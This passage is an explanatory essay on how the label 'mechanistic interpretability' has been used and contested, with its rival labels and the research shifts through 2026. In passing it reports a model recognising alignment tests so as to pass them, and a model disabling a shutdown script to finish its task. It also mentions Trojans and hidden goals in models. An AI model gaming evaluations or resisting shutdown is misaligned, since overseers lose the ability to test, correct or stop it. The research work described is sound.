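Belinkov's 2023 complaint was about a paper on representation engineering by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others. He called the work important but regretted that it ignored about five years of research on the same topics. This is odd evidence against mechanistic interpretability, because the paper presented its approach as an alternative to it. Hendrycks later co-wrote "The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability". Saphra and Wiegreffe nevertheless list Belinkov's complaint among those about the MI community. That makes some sense if the community includes everyone who came to interpretability through AI safety, but not if mechanistic interpretability is a method.

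Shauli Ravfogel, another NLP researcher, made two of the three accusations, missing citations and a lack of new findings, in response to a post about an autoencoder. He wrote that many of the post's claims, apart from the autoencoder itself, had appeared before, that the post left out much of the earlier work, and that this was "not atypical". He also suspected that many of the findings didn't need the autoencoder, which is a criticism of the method and would apply even if the post had cited all the earlier work.

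Jacob Andreas joked in 2023 that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Probing is correlational, so even if he was right, the MI community was not renaming causal analysis in this case. His better-known 2024 post was about the label "mechanistic" and didn't accuse anyone of copying a technique.

Stephen Casper, an MIT researcher who works on interpretability and on inputs designed to fool models, made a broader criticism. He told Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, that interpretability research in AI safety produced too few tools that engineers could use to find and fix faults. Most of it aimed at basic understanding, and he saw no particularly remarkable progress of that kind since about 2017. He also thought that the field neglected related work on Trojans, which are hidden triggers planted in a model's training data. He argued that finding a Trojan is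 an interpretability problem, but that security researchers usually study it.

This is closest to the accusation that the field found nothing new, but Casper was asking for useful results more than original ones. He would be satisfied by an old technique that reliably found Trojans, but not by a new discovery about induction heads that nobody could use. He later joined Sharkey, David Bau, Atticus Geiger and others in writing a review of the field's open problems, so he evidently didn't regard the field as a mere relabelling.

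The complaints are therefore much better evidence that MI papers leave out citations than that MI is renamed causal analysis. They are also short posts and remarks in conversation, and nobody has checked systematically how often MI papers omit relevant earlier work. For patching, this would be straightforward to check by counting how many of the papers that use the technique cite either of the 2020 studies.

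### What the older methods did not do

Defenders of the MI community can reply that it did not start with patching. Olah and colleagues published *Zoom In*, which focused on image models, in March 2020, a month before the gender bias and BERT studies appeared. *Zoom In* explained curve detectors largely through the weights between neurons. Mediation analysis can't provide this kind of explanation because it measures the size of an effect for a chosen set of inputs. It might identify a neuron as important for recognising curves without explaining how the neuron combines its inputs to detect them.

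This reply works well for the original circuits work and for Elhage and colleagues' weight-based analysis of small transformers. It works less well for later research that relies mainly on patching. A paper that finds important heads by swapping activations between two prompts uses the older method, even if it is labeled mechanistic interpretability. The reply is also stronger against Vig and colleagues than against the BERT study, which did test for an algorithm. But the BERT researchers already had a suitable algorithm because they had used it to build their examples, whereas Olah's team had to infer a possible algorithm from the network.

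The second reply is that MI researchers explained how components work together. Vig and colleagues did study this to some extent. They compared the effect of replacing all heads at once to the sum of the effects of replacing each head separately. The two differed by no more than about 11%, so the heads seemed to act largely independently. They also found that, of the three most influential heads, one attended to the person the stereotype suggests, one to the words just after that person, and one to the other person.

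This describes how heads divide the work but, unlike the account of induction heads, not how one head uses another's output. Even Saphra and Wiegreffe, who otherwise tend to see continuity, accept that the induction heads account was an advance. The accusation that the MI community found nothing new is therefore wrong about the community's best-known result.

Path patching is a more mixed case. It replaces only what one component passes to another, leaving the first component's other effects alone, so researchers can trace a circuit one connection at a time. Zhang and Nanda credit it to two MI papers from 2023, one of which is "Interpretability in the Wild". Statisticians already knew the underlying idea and call such quantities path-specific effects. Vig and colleagues recommended them in 2020 as a promising way to identify the exact mechanisms behind bias. Two years later, Meng and colleagues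 measured one when they froze the position-by-position blocks in their corrupted state and found that restoring the lowest layers then had little effect. The 2023 papers made the idea a practical way to map circuits of attention heads, so the accusation holds for the principle but not for the circuits that researchers found with it.

The accusation applies only partly, or not at all, to other popular methods. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda called activation patching "an existing technique" and presented only the faster, gradient-based estimate as his own. Sparse autoencoders provide no causal evidence by themselves, so they can't be a new name for causal analysis. But they do resemble earlier work by NLP researchers, who were already looking for sparse, readable representations of words in 2018.

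Defenders can also point out that specialists in causal methods now use the label. The full title of *Causal Abstraction* calls the theory a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, and Geiger and colleagues argue in the paper that interchange interventions underlie several of the field's existing methods. Mueller and colleagues propose mediation analysis as the common framework for interpretability research, and Mueller had already used mediation analysis in the 2021 agreement study.

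Their use of the label is weak evidence that it is accurate, because researchers can also adopt a name to reach a larger audience. These papers do support the critics on patching, since they place the field's main causal technique within a theory that originated elsewhere. But Mueller and colleagues did not think the older framework made the newer research redundant. They complained that researchers often discussed mechanisms without defining the causal units, and wanted them to use mediation analysis to specify whether they were studying neurons, attention heads or something else.

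## Which other names have been proposed, and what do they separate?

Mueller and colleagues' 2024 survey originally had "causal interpretability" in its subtitle, but this changed to "mechanistic interpretability" when *Computational Linguistics* published it the following year. Since 2022, researchers have proposed several other labels to compete with or qualify "mechanistic". Most are more precise, but none has replaced it.

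"Causal interpretability" groups studies by the kind of evidence they use. It covers experiments that change something in a model or its input and measure the effect, so it includes both the 2020 studies of gender bias and BERT and later work on circuits. Unlike the narrow technical sense of "mechanistic interpretability", it also includes behavioural tests that change only the prompt. It does not clearly cover causal conclusions that researchers draw from the weights alone.

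"Inner interpretability" specifies only that researchers look inside the model. The term comes from *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey by Tilman Räuker, Stephen Casper and two co-authors. They define an interpretability method as any process that describes an AI system's computations in terms people can understand, and call it "inner" if it helps people understand the system's internal structures and representations. This includes probes and circuits but not saliency maps.

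"Inner interpretability" is a plainer name for the broad technical sense of "mechanistic interpretability". The organisers of the 2025 NeurIPS workshop invited any work that used internal states to understand networks, and they could have called that subject inner interpretability. If that label had caught on, "mechanistic" might have kept its narrower meaning, but people broadened the existing term instead.

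### Concepts from the top down

Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and their co-authors introduced "representation engineering" in 2023 as an alternative to studying neurons and circuits. They borrowed from cognitive neuroscience the idea that patterns across a population of neurons can be a better unit of study than single neurons. Their top-down approach starts with a broad concept, such as honesty, and looks for patterns in the activations that correspond to it.

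In a typical experiment, researchers collect a model's activations on two sets of prompts, for example some that ask it to be honest and some that ask it to lie. They then find a direction v that separates the two sets. To read the concept from new activations h, they calculate h · v. To control it, they change the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

If v has length 1, adding αv to the activations raises the reading by α. For example, with h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the reading is 2. Adding 3v changes the activations to (3.8, 3.4) and the reading to 5. Researchers call this steering, and they can subtract v to weaken the concept instead.

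Steering provides causal evidence, but it does not explain how the model computed the direction or what later layers do with it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* therefore treats such manipulation as an extension of concept-based interpretability, and reserves "mechanistic" for attempts to uncover the precise computations that turn inputs into outputs. The organisers of the 2024 ICML workshop made the same distinction. This use of "mechanistic" excludes some causal work because it requires an account of the computational steps as well as causal evidence.

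### Explaining a network by its training

Researchers in developmental interpretability study how structure forms during training. Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet and others proposed the name in 2023, by analogy with developmental biology. They rely on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that measures, among other things, how much a network's weights can vary before its error rises noticeably. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby weight settings whose error is within a small amount ε of the minimum, then roughly

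V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is called the learning coefficient. Suppose a model has a single weight w. If its error is w², then λ is 1/2, and if its error is w⁴, then λ is 1/4. To keep the error below ε = 0.0001, w must lie between −0.01 and 0.01 in the first case, but can lie between −0.1 and 0.1 in the second. A lower λ means more settings do almost equally well, which in this theory is a sign of a simpler solution.

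Researchers estimate λ repeatedly during training and look for changes that may coincide with the formation of something new, such as induction heads. This could help supply the causal history that an account of a finished circuit leaves out. But λ is a single number for a whole network or a chosen part of it, so researchers still have to look inside to see what formed. A developmental study is therefore mechanistic in the narrow technical sense only if it also identifies the mechanism.

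### Google DeepMind's team changes its goal

Causal, inner and developmental interpretability differ in their methods or in what they study. In 2025 researchers began to divide mechanistic interpretability itself by goal, into "pragmatic" and "ambitious" kinds. That year Wiblin introduced his interview with Nanda by saying that the most ambitious vision of the field was "probably dead". *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 1 December 2025) explained why Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had given up complete reverse engineering to work instead on problems that seemed important for making artificial general intelligence go well.

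Their main example came from Anthropic. When the company ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. A team led by Jack Lindsey found a direction in the model's activations associated with recognising tests and subtracted it, after which the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

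Subtracting a direction is a form of steering, as used in representation engineering. It helped repair a safety test, although no one had explained how the model recognised such tests. Directions from sparse autoencoders did no better than those from the simpler method. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that the subtracted direction might contain concepts related to misbehaviour, so removing it could have caused some of what the tests then found. They didn't think this had happened, but considered it important to check.

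The team was also disappointed by its own research. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured them mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations from a small number of features. Better scores were hard to interpret because nobody knew how much error was acceptable. Classifiers built on these features were mostly no more reliable on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, contrary to what the researchers had expected. The team still found sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for.

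Larger autoencoders also kept finding concepts in the error left by smaller ones. From this and other work, Nanda and colleagues concluded that networks have some prominent, readable structure and a long tail of messy rules that also affect performance. Researchers had made progress on the readable part but little on the rest. Nanda's team could not rule out that complete reverse engineering would eventually work, but AI was advancing quickly, and researchers had already developed useful tools from very incomplete explanations.

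The team now chooses a safety goal, translates it into a measurable task on current models (a "proxy task"), and tries the simplest methods first. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers investigated this without examining the model's activations. They read its written reasoning and found it confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown came first, the model always complied.

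To explain how such a study belongs to their work, Nanda and colleagues took the phrase apart. "Mechanistic" means that researchers use a model's internals, and "interpretability" means that they are trying to understand the model:

| | Aims to understand the model | Has another aim |
|---|---|---|
| Uses internals | Finding a circuit | Steering a model so that it behaves as if no one is testing it |
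| Doesn't use internals | Reading a model's written reasoning | Ordinary machine learning |

The team used to work only in the top-left cell. It now works in three of the four cells and describes its scope as "mechanistic OR interpretability". Nanda and colleagues said that not all of this work was mechanistic interpretability, but that the wording was unimportant and they didn't particularly care what the team was called. The team kept its name, but the title of the post used "interpretability" without "mechanistic".

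Even the definition in the top-left cell is broader than reverse engineering. In 2022 Nanda had defined the field by its goal of recovering algorithms. Three years later, he and his colleagues adopted this broader technical definition, partly because many people in the community worked on sparse autoencoders, which in their opinion were too inaccurate to count as reverse engineering and concerned representations, not mechanisms. They also addressed their advice to "mech interp researchers", people with particular skills and tools that they could apply to other problems. In this usage the phrase identifies people even when they are working on problems outside the field, as Saphra and Wiegreffe had argued it often did.

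### The case for staying ambitious

Within a week, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). Gao called it "ambitious mechanistic interpretability" and defined it as the attempt to fully understand how neural networks work. Elhage and colleagues had not added "ambitious" in 2021, so the new name is a retronym, like "acoustic guitar", which people needed only after electric guitars became common.

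Gao compared pragmatic methods to debugging a program by making it print messages as it runs. Each message gives a little information, and a programmer can easily form the wrong picture. A debugger, which lets the programmer inspect the program directly, can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Direct inspection would matter most if two explanations predicted the same behaviour, for example if a model might be hiding its intentions. Gao also argued that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will fail on a future model.

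Gao thought progress had been good. The indirect-object circuit from 2022 contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and left out the blocks that process each position separately. His team could explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team had trained new models to have sparse connections, while the 2022 study examined an existing model, which makes the difference less impressive. Gao guessed that the techniques could extend to existing models. He also wrote that every current method still scored zero on the strictest tests researchers could devise, so they had to measure progress with weaker tests.

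One commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* doubted that the goal made sense, because models contain more detail about the world than anyone could hold in mind. The commenter argued that unlimited time to answer one question at a time wouldn't help, since being certain of an answer would require checking that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model made it wrong. If researchers would settle for answers that were merely more reliable, the commenter saw no reason to call the work ambitious instead of pragmatic. This is a good objection to the label "ambitious" but a weaker one to the research, which the commenter mostly supported.

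A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that curiosity often drives important scientific advances and that nobody can plan their uses beforehand. Nanda and colleagues thought this might be true and wanted part of the field to keep working that way. They recommended that researchers limit open-ended exploration, often to about two weeks, and then decide whether to continue. They also wanted reverse engineering to continue as one approach among many.

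*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), a post on a personal blog, criticises the combination of the two approaches. It argues that studying internals takes extra work, but the pragmatic approach judges the results by the same measurements as methods that take less work. The projects that survive may then be those that improve a score, whether or not anyone learns how the model works. The post's example is natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026 to translate a model's activations into readable text. Anthropic warned that the text could describe things that weren't in the activations, and that nobody could trace which part of an activation had produced it. It therefore called the method "non-mechanistic", so research on internals could still fall outside the term "mechanistic".

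The post is right that a better score doesn't necessarily mean better understanding, but a task can be designed to test understanding. In one experiment that Nanda and colleagues recommended, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked others to find it. Finding the goal would require learning something about the model, though not necessarily how it worked step by step.

### Neurons again, under the old name

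In October 2026 Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, argued that researchers had been too quick to abandon the original approach. His essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, described two ways to do mechanistic interpretability. Researchers can study a network's own neurons and circuits, or they can train a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to extract features and study those instead. He wrote that the field "began with the first approach" and turned to the second because neurons seemed to be hopeless mixtures.

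Cammarata now thought that he and Olah had misread some of the evidence. *Zoom In* had shown a car feature apparently spreading into neurons for dogs, as though the network had stored it there for later layers to recover. According to Cammarata, no later neuron reads that combination. In a preliminary study of the language model Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90% had one main function. A technical study by his colleagues, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), supported the essay.

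Cammarata's essay is the clearest example of keeping both the original aim and the original name, but readable neurons would be only part of an explanation. Olah compares them to the variables in a program, and researchers must still work out how the program uses them. There may also be too many neurons to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

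In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026) still judged the Goodfire work by Elhage and colleagues' 2021 definition. The user pointed out that the purpose of reverse engineering was to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour, and asked for tests on nonsense text, malicious prompts and patterns the model had never seen.

Other researchers returned to neurons but put less emphasis on the name. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already traced circuits through neurons and found that neurons gave as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders did. In November, Anthropic published two posts under the plain heading "interpretability". *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output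 as well as what makes them fire. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

In their second post, which had a pragmatic aim, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text, steer models and find behaviours that training had hidden in them. Neurons were usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples at detecting harmful text, but about as good as trained methods at steering models. Researchers can therefore return to neurons, the original objects of study, without pursuing the original goal.

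Ten days later, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change much like DeepMind's. Lindsey (2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*) wrote that the team had historically focused on "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models", but over the past year had shifted towards research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. By December 2026, then, the goal in the 2021 definition was no longer the main one even at Anthropic, which had published it. One reason for the shift was that newer models could solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, which made the method that worked on Gemini less dependable and the study of internals more urgent.

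Cammarata's essay therefore still uses the original name for the original aim, but Gao had to add "ambitious" to specify that aim, and a team at DeepMind kept the name after giving up the aim. The table shows how much of the work under each alternative label would qualify as "mechanistic interpretability" in each of the term's four senses.

| Label | Narrow technical sense | Broad technical sense | Narrow cultural sense | Broad cultural sense |
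|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal interpretability | Most | Most | Some | All |
| Inner interpretability | Some | All | Some | All |
| Representation engineering | Little | Most | Disputed | Most |
| Developmental interpretability | Some | Most | Most | All |
| Pragmatic interpretability | Some | Some | Most | Most |
| Ambitious mechanistic interpretability | Most | All | Most | All |
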